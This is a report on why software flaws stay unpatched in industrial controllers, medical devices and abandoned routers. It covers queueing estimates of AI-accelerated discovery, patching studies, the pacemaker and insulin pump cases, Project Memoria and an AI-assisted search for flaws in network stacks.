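The model follows one flaw at a time, so each patch goes out at the same speed no matter how many others are waiting. This is its biggest omission, given how many flaws AI is now finding. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats flaws as a queue. New flaws arrive, and each leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Defenders can do only so much work at once, so if flaws arrive faster than defenders can patch them, the queue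 grows and each flaw waits longer.

In one illustration, AI makes discovery, patching and exploitation all four times faster. The average length of the queue doesn't change, but successful exploits rise fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If discovery and exploitation speed up but patching doesn't, they rise to 13.23. These figures are only indicative, because patches and exploits add up to less than arrivals, and the two totals should be equal in a queue that has stopped growing. The fourfold rise doesn't depend on these figures, because multiplying every rate by four is the same as running the whole process four times as fast.

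There are four times as many exploits because four times as many flaws arrive, though each flaw is no more likely to end in an exploit than before. The increase would end if AI eventually exhausted the supply of flaws, a possibility that Educated Guesswork allows for. But if programmers or AI models keep adding flaws as fast as others find them, defenders who only match the attackers' speed will suffer more break-ins every year than before.

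## Industrial control systems and medical devices

Machines that run physical equipment or treat patients are among the slowest to get patches. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a refinery or the ventilation in an office block. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, also counts medical equipment as OT. Factories and hospitals follow different rules, but their machines are hard to patch for similar reasons.

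A factory controller or hospital scanner may stay in service for ten or twenty years, long after its programmers have moved on to other products. Many of these machines also run day and night, so there is no idle time for maintenance.

Lee, who works for the network equipment company Cisco, adds that such systems are often certified only for a defined set of software. If a scanner runs on Windows and Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the hospital may have to wait until the scanner's maker confirms that the fix is safe to install. This caution is needed because a bad update to a ventilator or a chemical reactor can injure people, a more serious harm than an afternoon lost to a faulty office laptop.

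### Why a factory controller waits for its patch

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine or one part of a process. In a short cycle that often repeats many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a program that the plant's engineers wrote, and switches motors and valves on or off. In a waterworks, for example, the program may start a pump when the water in a tank falls below two meters and stop it at four.

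An industrial controller runs firmware supplied by the manufacturer and, on top of it, a control program supplied by the plant's engineers. A security patch usually changes the firmware, and the engineers then have to make sure that their program still behaves as before. A slight slowdown that would be harmless on a laptop can also be a problem on a controller, which has to respond to its sensors within a fixed time.

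A patch normally takes effect only after a restart. Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2023) point out in *ICSPatch* that this rules out conventional patching for equipment that can't stop. While the waterworks controller restarts, nothing monitors the level in the tank. A few minutes without monitoring may not matter for a water tank, but could ruin a batch of chemicals or damage a furnace. Some plants have a second controller that can take over. Rajput and colleagues built a tool that repairs flaws in control programs in memory while the programs run, though engineers would still want to test the repair before using it on a live process.

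Most plants wait for a planned shutdown to install patches. Huff, Gandu and Novák write in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) that changes to OT need extensive planning, downtime and rigorous testing, and that the usual advice to patch early and often is rarely feasible. Parsons writes in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that security staff have to work closely with a plant's engineers to put safety first.

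Suppose a plant shuts down once a year and its engineers need two months to test an update. If the manufacturer releases the Unpack fix at a random time, the plant will install it eight months later on average, after two months of testing and six of waiting for a shutdown. If the fix comes out six weeks before a shutdown, the engineers won't finish testing in time, and the controller will run the flawed version for over a year.

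### How often owners update industrial devices

In an early attempt to measure these delays, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices publicly reachable over the internet in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*. Fewer than 30 percent of the devices moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability becoming public. By comparison, the organizations in Verizon's 2024 report took about 55 days to patch half of their known exploited vulnerabilities. The two studies cover different years and kinds of flaws, but on these numbers industrial owners were slower than other organizations, though not drastically slower.

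A later study, *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020), found much less patching. It used serial numbers and other identifying details in public scan records to follow more than 10,000 individual devices over four years. The table shows the share of devices on which it observed at least one firmware update, and the share that owners replaced.

| Manufacturer | Main use | Updated | Replaced |
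|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Factory controllers | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley | Factory controllers | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium | Building controls | 22–30% | 5.7% |

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the mix of devices, since building controllers received updates at least twelve times as often as factory controllers. Dodson and colleagues suggest this is because one contractor often maintains a building's whole control system and can install an update and test everything together. A contractor maintaining a single factory machine has no responsibility for the rest of the plant. The Siemens figure is the least certain of the three, because only about 30 percent of the Siemens devices reported a serial number the researchers could track.

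More recent scans still find old flaws. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found 68,243 industrial devices on the public internet. About 1,200 of them were MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw, public since January 2018, that could let an attacker run commands on them. The manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, was also still offering a firmware version with another known flaw, from 2021, so an owner could have updated and remained vulnerable.

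Rodda and Mavroudis also found that about half of the Siemens controllers had no fix for known flaws. This figure measures something different from the 0.5 percent in the earlier study, which looks far worse. A single scan counts a new controller that shipped with repaired firmware as patched, even if nobody has ever updated it. Dodson and colleagues followed the same devices over time and found that the newest hardware and software kept coming online while old devices stayed unchanged. The share of patched devices can therefore rise even when owners install hardly any patches.

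All these studies share a sampling problem. Manufacturers tell customers not to connect controllers directly to the internet, so owners who do may be more careless than most. Some of the devices in the samples are also researchers' decoys. Dodson and colleagues hypothesize that better-protected plants are slow to patch too, because an update may have to pass through a contractor, an installer and a round of tests.

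Careless owners are hard to reach. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 industrial systems on the internet, about 70 percent of them on consumer and mobile networks. Public registration records for these connections often name the telephone company instead of the business that owns the equipment. Emailing owners after Heartbleed raised patching by nearly half, but researchers may not be able to find out whom to email about these industrial systems.

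### Warnings that come without a fix

Sometimes even a careful owner has no patch to install. CISA published a record 508 advisories on industrial products in 2025, covering 2,155 CVEs, up from 67 advisories covering 103 CVEs in 2011, according to Forescout (2026), a company that sells security software for such equipment. The 2025 count understates the total, because only 22 percent of the industrial flaws that manufacturers and other response teams published directly that year had a matching CISA advisory.

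Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security company's annual report, says that 25 percent of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor a compensating control, while the press release from Dragos (2026) gives the figure as 26 percent. The share with no patch must be at least as high, because these figures exclude advisories that offer no patch but do offer a compensating control, such as putting the device behind a firewall. Dragos also describes cases where it reported flaws that attackers were already using and then waited more than 90 days for the manufacturer to announce them.

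A plant owner who can't install an available patch yet needs another way to reduce the risk in the meantime. Huff and colleagues looked for such alternatives in all 1,391 entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog as of August 1, 2025. Only 13 percent came with specific instructions for what to do instead of patching. Another 5 percent had advice too general to act on, and the rest had none. About an eighth of the manufacturers' advisories were easily machine-readable, so owners have to go through many web pages to find out whether an alternative exists.

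The researchers estimate that 65 percent of the KEV entries could plausibly occur in industrial settings. They had a language model sort the affected products into categories, then judged which categories plants commonly use. Most of the matches are ordinary products such as Windows, web browsers and firewalls, and only two entries were specifically for industrial control software. The estimate is weak evidence of how many plants have these flaws, but it does show that much of the software in a plant is the same software that an office would patch within weeks.

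### Flaws that are part of the design

Unpack's flaw was a mistake that one extra line of code corrected, but many industrial devices are insecure even when they work exactly as their designers intended. Modbus, a widely used protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) for industrial equipment, has no passwords or encryption. A controller that uses it will carry out any correctly formed command, whoever sends it.

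The designers of industrial protocols such as Modbus expected commands to travel over dedicated cables inside a plant, where only someone already on the site could send them. Manufacturers later adapted the protocols to ordinary networks, and many owners then connected those networks to the internet. In 2024, according to Rodda and Mavroudis, attackers disabled the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings using malware called FrostyGoop, which sent Modbus commands and didn't need a programming error in the controllers.

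If a manufacturer released firmware that rejected any command without a password, the plant would stop, because the operators' screens and the other controllers would still send commands without one. To require passwords, the owner has to change both ends of every connection, often on equipment from several manufacturers, and some older devices can't support them.

In 2014, Siemens added encryption and authentication, a check on who is sending a command, to its own protocol. Newer controllers got the change through a firmware update, but the update didn't work on the older S7-300 series, which remains open to eavesdropping and false commands. BACnet, the main protocol for heating, lighting and elevators in large buildings, now has a secure version too, but Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) says that adopting it in practice means buying new hardware. Fixing equipment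 like this takes a redesign, so owners of older devices have to replace them to get the fix.

The most detailed study of these flaws is OT:ICEFALL, by researchers at Forescout. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) describes the team's analysis of the network traffic and code of 45 product families from ten major manufacturers. Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability, and the paper counts 53 vulnerabilities in all. The first public version of the study had 56, which CISA (2022) listed in four groups: insecure engineering protocols, weak encryption or authentication, insecure firmware updates, and the ability to run an attacker's code through the device's normal functions. Forescout later raised the total on its *OT:ICEFALL* page to 61 flaws in products from 13 manufacturers.

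The last of CISA's four groups involves the control programs that engineers send to a controller over the network to change what it does. None of the systems in the study checked a digital signature to confirm that a program came from an authorized engineer, so an attacker who learned how to send a program could send a harmful one. A physical switch with separate running and programming positions can prevent this by allowing changes only in the programming position, but only 17 percent of the devices had one. Even then, an attacker could wait until an engineer turned the switch for maintenance.

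Firmware updates were a weak point too. Of the devices in the study, 78 percent had no cryptographic signature on their firmware, so they could accept an altered version from an attacker. The discontinued router that contains Unpack, by contrast, accepts only its maker's firmware. A signature check like this protects the owner while the manufacturer still issues updates, but once the updates end, it prevents anyone else from fixing the firmware.

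Of these products, 74 percent had a security certificate, so certification did not help buyers avoid them. Wetzels and colleagues blame vague standards and narrow tests. For example, a tester may confirm that the engineer's software requires a password without checking whether the controller does. If only the software requires one, an attacker can bypass the software and send commands straight to the controller.

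Several manufacturers disputed that their products had flaws. Emerson did not regard five of the reported problems as vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them. Yokogawa refused a CVE number for unsigned firmware in one of its controllers. The researchers say they accepted a manufacturer's view in fewer than five cases and failed to reach agreement on more than ten issues. Some manufacturers regard an insecure option as a feature if it keeps old equipment working, which is understandable because customers would complain if it were removed. But a flaw without a CVE doesn't appear in KEV or the Qualys curves, so the measured tail of unpatched flaws omits a class of problems that owners can rarely patch.

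Forescout chose products that were common among its customers, and it sells tools for monitoring these products, so its sample of the industry is not neutral. Some of the 53 flaws, such as fixed passwords and weak encryption, are ordinary mistakes that new firmware could correct. But all 45 product families failed, and the team tested its findings on the products or had the manufacturers confirm them, so the result is hard to dismiss.

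### From the device maker to the patient

Suppose that an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, also contains Unpack. The pump's manufacturer first has to find out that the pump uses the library. It then adds version 2.4 and tests whether the pump still delivers the right dose and sounds its alarms. This takes longer than testing a web browser, as most people would want.

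The patch usually doesn't need new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although many people believe it does. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* notes that the FDA has repeatedly told manufacturers that they are responsible for delivering security updates. The agency considers these updates routine, so they often need no additional review. The exceptions are changes that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that changed how the pump calculates a dose might need a new review, but one that only replaced Unpack 2.3 with 2.4 normally would not.

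*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* finds that most device makers are still slow to deliver security updates, even though FDA rules allow them to move faster. Manufacturers' own testing, and their reluctance to pay for it, probably cause more of the delay than the FDA does. The belief that the FDA is to blame is convenient for manufacturers that would rather not spend money on old products.

Next the hospital has to install the patch. Its technicians may have to find hundreds of pumps across many wards, and they can't update a pump while it is attached to a patient. Some devices need a visit from the manufacturer's representative.

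The equipment that delivers the update can itself be flawed. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of the FDA's public warnings, describes an October 2018 warning about vulnerabilities in Medtronic's CareLink programmers, which clinics use with implanted heart devices. The programmers normally got their own software over Medtronic's network or from a USB drive that a representative brought.

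The last step in patching an implant is up to the patient. Someone has to explain the flaw, persuade the patient to come to a clinic, and decide with them whether the update is worth having.

### A pacemaker update and an insulin pump recall

In August 2017 Abbott released new firmware for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, a company it had acquired. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected model. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to keep the heart from beating too slowly, and doctors adjust these models by radio. The security company MedSec had found that an attacker could bypass the check on who was sending the radio commands, and could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the device.

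An attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and close to the patient, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). Researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack, but no exploit code was available. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed, according to the safety notice reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017).

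The FDA approved this update before Abbott released it. Patients had to visit a clinic to have it installed. The installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. Based on an earlier update, Abbott expected 0.161 percent of devices to fall back to the old firmware, 0.023 percent to lose their settings, and 0.003 percent to stop working altogether.

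At these rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would result in about 750 failed installations and 14 pacemakers that stopped working. If we treat a pacemaker failure and a successful attack as equally bad, the update was worthwhile only for patients whose chance of a successful attack was above 3 in 100,000 over the remaining life of the device. In practice the threshold was lower, because clinic staff can respond if a pacemaker fails during the update, while an attack could happen away from medical help. The FDA suggested that patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat have the update where temporary pacing equipment was available.

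The FDA and Abbott told doctors to raise the matter at the next regular visit and did not recommend surgery to replace the devices. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* reports a study in which 25 percent of patients had the update at that visit and none had a pacing failure. A survival curve would count the other 75 percent as unpatched, which would be a poor result for office software. Here it may partly reflect sensible decisions by patients and doctors who weighed the small known risk of the update against the risk of an attack that nobody had yet seen happen.

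In April 2018, Abbott released an update for its implanted defibrillators, which can shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. Some older models could not accept the update, so doctors could switch off those devices' radios instead. This protected patients from radio attacks but meant losing the radio's benefits.

No security update was available for some Medtronic insulin pumps. On June 27, 2019, the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned patients with the MiniMed 508 and several Paradigm models to switch to a different pump. These pumps, worn outside the body, deliver insulin through a thin tube under the skin. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019) explained to its members that someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and change the dose or stop the insulin. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar,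 and too little can let acids build up in the blood.

Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with any software or patch, according to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site. The FDA's recall record lists the device's design as the cause. So the company offered patients replacements. It had identified about 4,000 people in the United States who might be using the old pumps and was asking distributors to help find others. In January 2023, three and a half years later, it wrote to customers again, which suggests some of the old pumps were still in use.

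Replacing a few thousand pumps worn on a belt is manageable, but doing the same for 465,000 pacemakers would have meant surgery, with its own risks, for every patient. Abbott's pacemakers could be updated, so patients did not have to choose between an operation and a permanent flaw.

### New rules and old hospital equipment

A US law passed by Congress in December 2022 is meant to prevent another case like Medtronic's. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To sell such a device, a company must show the FDA how it will look for and address flaws after the sale. It must release routine patches on a regular schedule and urgent ones as soon as possible. It must also provide a list of the device's software components, so the infusion pump's manufacturer could no longer claim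 not to know about Unpack.

But these duties apply only to applications to sell a device that were submitted on or after March 29, 2023. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 doesn't have to meet them unless the manufacturer later makes a change that needs a new review. The manufacturer can keep selling that model, and hospitals can keep using it. The section also doesn't require hospitals to install the patches that companies must make available.

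The effect will therefore be slow. If hospitals kept their devices for ten years and replaced a tenth of them every year, by December 2026 they would have bought about 37 percent of their devices since the section took effect. Some of those would be older models that it doesn't cover, so at least 63 percent of all devices would still depend on their manufacturers' goodwill.

Published figures on flaws in hospital equipment mostly count advisories rather than affected devices. Of the 3,637 industrial advisories that CISA published between March 2010 and January 2026, 178 were about medical devices, according to Forescout. Healthcare was the eighth most affected sector over the whole period but the fourth in 2025. That rise could reflect more flaws or just more people looking for them. Many of the flaws that affect a hospital are also in its building controls and networks rather than its medical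 devices. OT:ICEFALL found that Forescout's customers had nearly 30,000 of the vulnerable devices it covered, 16 percent of them in healthcare. Only manufacturing had more.

Hospitals also add new flaws when they connect old equipment to modern networks, often through a small converter that translates between a serial cable and the network. In April 2026 Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* reported 22 new vulnerabilities in converters made by Lantronix and Silex. An attacker could use them to interrupt the connection or alter the data passing through it, including a patient's vital signs. In the laboratory, the researchers changed readings on their way to the monitoring screen. The manufacturers have issued updates, but a hospital has to remember that it owns the converters, and someone making an inventory of monitors and pumps may well overlook them.

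### How often attackers use these flaws

Attacks on industrial and medical devices are surprisingly rare given how many of these devices have known flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts 2,203 industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025 rated high or critical. Only 29 of them (1.3 percent) had a confirmed attack, close to VulnCheck's figure for software in general. Dragos reports a higher share, 4 percent, for the advisories it reviewed.

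Dragos also considers most industrial flaws less urgent than their ratings imply. It judged that only about 3 percent of those in 2025 needed immediate action. Another 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protective measure, and 27 percent were not worth fixing. If that is right, much of the slow patching in factories is reasonable, and a plant that waits for its annual shutdown may be making a better decision than one that stops production for every advisory.

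Dodson and colleagues looked for attackers directly by examining a year of records from 120 decoy controllers and similar devices in 22 countries. Of about 80,000 interactions, only about 1,000 were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of those came from variants of Mirai, a program that breaks into devices by guessing their passwords and does not specifically target industrial equipment. The researchers also searched 70 million posts on criminal forums and found little skill or interest in industrial systems. They suggest that criminals stay away because the equipment is too varied, the expertise is too expensive, and a controller has little computing power to steal.

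Their study ended in 2020 and covered criminals attacking large numbers of devices. Some governments have been more persistent. Dragos attributes power outages in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 to a pair of hacking groups it tracks. In December 2025, one of them attacked heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland and tried to affect the equipment itself. Even with the Ukrainian heating attack, the list of physical disruptions is short after ten years of warnings, and most of them happened in or near a war.

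Some attacks surely go unnoticed. Dragos found adequate monitoring of industrial networks in only 46 percent of its assessments, and 30 percent of the incidents it investigated began with a malfunction that the owner couldn't explain. A low count of exploited flaws is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare for this equipment than it would be for office software. An attacker who can send Modbus commands to a controller without a password doesn't need to exploit a flaw with a CVE number, so EmberOT's count doesn't include the attack.

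Most disruption at industrial companies comes through their ordinary computers. SANS (2025), a security training organization, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that 21.5 percent of organizations had had an incident in the past year. About four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organizations hit by ransomware in 2025. The criminals typically lock Windows servers that operators use to monitor and control the plant, while the controllers themselves keep working. WannaCry likewise disrupted hospitals mainly through Windows computers. Patches exist for these Windows machines, though installing them is still awkward.

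Stolen or weak passwords often matter more than unpatched flaws, because patching every controller does not stop an attacker who logs in as an engineer. In 73 percent of the incidents Dragos has investigated, the attackers had compromised credentials for a VPN, which lets staff connect from outside, or for a jump host, the computer through which staff then reach the plant's equipment.

The two routes overlap, however. At several American electricity and water utilities, Dragos found that a group it calls Sylvanite had exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products and then extracted passwords from the network. Such an incident could count among the 73 percent even though it began with a vulnerability. The flaws were in equipment at the edge of the network, which an owner can patch without stopping the plant. Utilities that can't update their controllers can therefore still gain a lot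 from updating such equipment.

The shortage of expertise that has kept criminals away may not last. Dodson and colleagues warned in 2020 that a powerful tool in the hands of unskilled attackers could change the threat very quickly, as happened when Mirai's creator published its code. Azurite, another group that Dragos tracks, already uses published proof-of-concept code quickly, before owners have time to install patches. In April 2026 Forescout still thought that finding the most serious weaknesses in industrial systems required human experts who knew how the equipment behaves. If AI models can supply that knowledge, attackers will be able to use it against controllers that have not changed since the warnings began.

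## Abandoned devices and firmware that no one maintains

Unlike a plant waiting for its annual shutdown or a hospital waiting for a pump maker, the owner of an abandoned device can't expect to patch it eventually, because either nobody will write a fix or the device can't accept one. The discontinued router that contains Unpack, for example, will run the flawed code until somebody throws it away.

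### How a device loses its source of fixes

Often the maker stops issuing fixes for a product, and the date it does so is called end of support. A router works as well the day after that date as the day before, so most households have no reason to notice. The FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. According to CyberInsider, criminals were breaking into unsupported Linksys models such as the E1200, E4200 and WRT610N. Ending support isn't necessarily negligent, because a maker earns money from a router only once, when it sells it, but has to keep engineers and test equipment for every model it still supports.

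The maker may also go out of business. Insteon, an American smart-home company, shut down in April 2022 with almost no warning and turned off the servers that its customers' equipment relied on. A group of customers bought the business two months later and restarted it, but few failed companies have customers willing to do that. Once the engineers have left and the servers are off, nobody may have both the source code and a way to deliver an update.

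Owners sometimes can't easily tell who made their device. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) describes a router that VulnCheck bought on Amazon from a small New York company. The hardware came from the Chinese manufacturer ZBT, whose products are also sold under other brands in Canada, Australia, the Philippines, Germany and Russia. The address of a forgotten internet domain was hidden in the firmware. When VulnCheck took over the domain, hundreds of routers, almost all of them in China, began reporting to it. A seller that only puts its name on the box may be unable to remove such code.

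A maker that is still in business can leave a flaw unfixed because it doesn't know its product has one. In 2016 the security company Exodus Intelligence found a flaw in IPnet, networking software owned by Wind River. According to Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria*, Wind River patched the flaw silently, meaning that it fixed the problem without documenting it publicly or obtaining a CVE number. So companies that had built IPnet into their products had no warning that they needed the new version. Forescout rediscovered the flaw in 2020 and spent months persuading Wind River to give it a CVE number. Advisories then appeared for ABB and Rockwell controllers, GE healthcare devices, BD infusion pumps and Siemens gas turbines.

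Other flaws are in code that nobody can rewrite. The first code an iPhone runs when it starts is in read-only memory, which cannot be changed after the chip is made. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in this code that affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple used different code in later chips but could not change it in phones it had already sold. The danger to most owners was small, though, because an attacker had to hold the phone, connect it by cable, and repeat the exploit after each restart.

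Makers can patch most firmware for as long as they choose to support it, even when the flaw is old. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) described a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that underlies most server firmware. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). An attacker can use it to bypass Secure Boot, which checks that a computer loads only approved software when it starts. A fix exists, but Anthropic warns that it could take months to reach machines in use. Affected servers that their makers no longer support will probably never get it.

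### How a fix travels through shared network code

IPnet's flaw reached so many products because device makers commonly buy or copy their TCP/IP stack, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. A stack is hard to write well, and customers don't choose an infusion pump for its networking code, so reusing one that already works makes sense.

Project Memoria, which Forescout ran with several partners in 2020 and 2021, found flaws in 14 of these stacks. The stacks were nearly two decades old on average, and the two oldest dated from 1993. Many of the flaws resembled Unpack's. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33*, which covers one phase of the project, attributes the flaws it covers to poor programming practices such as failing to check incoming data.

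A fix for a stack may have to pass through three companies before it reaches a device's owner. The stack's author releases a new version. A chip maker that supplies the stack with its chips then adds that version to its own software package, and the device maker uses the package to build firmware for each affected model. When Project Memoria found 13 flaws in Nucleus, a stack owned by Siemens, Siemens released patches, but Forescout explained that other companies using Nucleus still had to provide updates for their own devices.

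Any of these companies can stop the process. If the chip maker has discontinued its chip, a device maker that wants to help its customers has to adapt the new version of the stack itself, perhaps without an engineer who remembers the product.

Expensive, fully supported equipment also depends on code its makers did not write. Between October 15 and November 19, 2026, the security company Eclypsium tracked 373 advisories from 23 makers of infrastructure equipment. Of these, 38 fixed flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalog, and 33 of those concerned components the makers had taken from elsewhere, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026). The components were mainly PHP, Node.js and the remote-login program OpenSSH. The share may be unusually high because these were the weeks after PHP2Shell.

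PHP2Shell has also proved more harmful than it looked in October. ThreatRoundup reports that attackers have combined it with other flaws to take full control of Palo Alto Networks and Check Point firewalls. Check Point has described attacks in which the intruders then wiped servers. As in the October attacks, the firewalls needed new firmware from their makers.

### How 422 vendors responded

Project Memoria covered 97 flaws, including 19 that the security company JSOF had found earlier. Forescout identified 422 device vendors that might be using the affected stacks and shared the list with several government agencies. The table shows what the vendors had announced when the project ended in late 2021.

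| Public response | Vendors |
|---|---|
| None | 341 |
| Not affected | 41 |
| Still investigating | 4 |
| Affected, patches published | 23 |
| Affected, working on patches | 3 |
| Affected, will not provide patches | 10 |

Forescout calculates that only 23 of the 422 vendors, or 5.5 percent, had patched. That figure makes the response look worse than it was, because many of the vendors had nothing to patch. Of the 77 that finished checking and published the answer, slightly more than half were unaffected. If the silent vendors were similar, about 200 of the 422 had affected products, and 12 percent of those had published patches. Of the 36 vendors that acknowledged a problem, 64 percent had published patches. The silent vendors probably did worse, although some may have told their customers privately.

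A vendor's silence is a problem even when its products are safe, because customers can't tell an unaffected device from a neglected one. Inspecting the device is also a hard way to find out, since devices don't normally show which stack they use.

A year later, 14 more vendors had published advisories, bringing the total to 95. Forescout calculates in *What Project Memoria Foretold About TCP/IP Security and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* that the remaining vendors would need more than 20 years at that pace. Some responses were late or vague. Schneider Electric published patches 308 days after one set of flaws became public, and Juniper published an advisory 366 days after another. Nihon Kohden, which makes medical equipment, took 269 days to publish a letter saying that some of its devices used Nucleus. The letter didn't name the devices or tell customers what to do.

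Forescout found about 250,000 affected devices among the organizations it monitors, and 67 percent of the organizations had at least one. Printers made up 34 percent of the devices, internet phones 20 percent and infusion pumps 4 percent. Healthcare organizations had almost 500 affected devices each on average, from about 12 vendors. A hospital's security staff would therefore have had to follow updates from about a dozen companies, each with its own schedule and installation method.

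It is harder to say whether the danger fell over time. Forescout searched the public internet for devices running two of the stacks. The number running the Nucleus operating system dropped by 25 percent in six months of 2021, then leveled off at 1,100 to 1,200 by August 2022. Over roughly the same two years, the number running NicheStack rose by almost 50 percent. As of April 2024, Forescout (2024) counted fewer than 1,000 Nucleus devices and about 5,500 with NicheStack, which it called a significant reduction.

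None of these counts measures patching. The searches match the stack's name in a device's replies, and a patched device may still include that name. A device also drops out of the count when its owner moves it behind a firewall or unplugs it. Forescout acknowledges that it is hard to know whether its research affected the numbers.

Attackers have used at least one of the project's flaws. In March 2022 CISA added one of the JSOF flaws to the KEV catalog and gave federal agencies two weeks to patch it. An agency could meet that deadline only if it knew which of its devices contained the affected stack and the makers of those devices had released new firmware.

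### Searching the same kind of code with AI

In November 2026 Forescout published the results of a new search for flaws, this time using AI. The researchers examined ten stacks, seven of which they had studied before. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* that they built their system around Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools. First, code scanners flagged patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as copying more data than the reserved memory can hold. AI agents then checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the problem, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

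The system produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after duplicates were removed. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them as vulnerabilities. Of these, 66 were new, and about half of those were of high or critical severity. The automated analysis took about ten hours and the validation about 80 hours. Model costs were between $1,200 and $2,300, or $18 to $35 for each new vulnerability.

Forescout compares the 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis during Project Memoria. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports the nine months as the researchers' estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. The real saving was smaller because, as Pogorelec notes, the 90 hours and the costs leave out the team's preparation. The team had used records of its earlier investigations to write 32 rules for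 the scanners, then reviewed and refined them by hand. It also had to improve the instructions for the AI agents and prepare environments in which the software could run. The model costs also exclude the researchers' pay.

But most of that preparation only has to be done once. A team that already has the system can apply it to an eleventh stack with far less work than the first ten required, and a criminal group could build something similar. The researchers used a small budget and models that anyone can buy access to because they wanted to see what attackers might manage.

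The system rediscovered only 40 percent of the flaws that researchers already knew about in these stacks, according to Sugue (2026) in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*. If it missed unknown flaws at a similar rate, there are many more to find. It also found 66 new flaws, mostly in stacks that specialists had already examined, which suggests that Project Memoria had left many undiscovered. Some of the 66 were presumably in the three stacks that were new to the team.

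An attacker targeting abandoned devices often won't have the source code, but can buy an old device and copy its compiled firmware. Sugue reports that analyzing compiled software cost about six times as much as analyzing source code and took twice as long. Scanning and inspecting all ten stacks cost $935, or about $94 each. At six times that price, searching a stack in compiled form would cost less than $600.

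The team reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON product lines, and other vendors are still investigating. Pogorelec writes that some of the flaws are in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them.

When no one maintains a device's firmware, reporting a flaw can't lead to a fix. A report may prompt owners to isolate or replace the device, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret isn't much better if someone else can find it for a few hundred dollars.

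### Old routers for rent

Criminals already make money by infecting neglected routers and selling access to other criminals, who send their own traffic through the household's internet connection. A router used this way is called a residential proxy. If a thief in another country uses one to log in to a stolen bank account, the login appears to come from an ordinary home nearby. A group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator is called a botnet.

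The FBI notice of May 2025 described unsupported routers that criminals had infected with variants of a program called TheMoon. Two services, 5Socks and Anyproxy, sold access to such routers. CyberInsider explains that the attackers didn't need new flaws because they could still exploit known ones in routers that no longer received updates.

A larger case followed in March 2026. The FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026) describes malware on routers and other connected devices in about 163 countries. SocksEscort, the service that sold access to these devices, had compromised about 369,000 of them since 2020, according to HSToday's *FBI Warns AVrecon Malware Compromised 369,000 Routers Worldwide in Proxy Network Scheme*. Its customers used the connections for schemes such as account takeovers and unemployment-insurance fraud.

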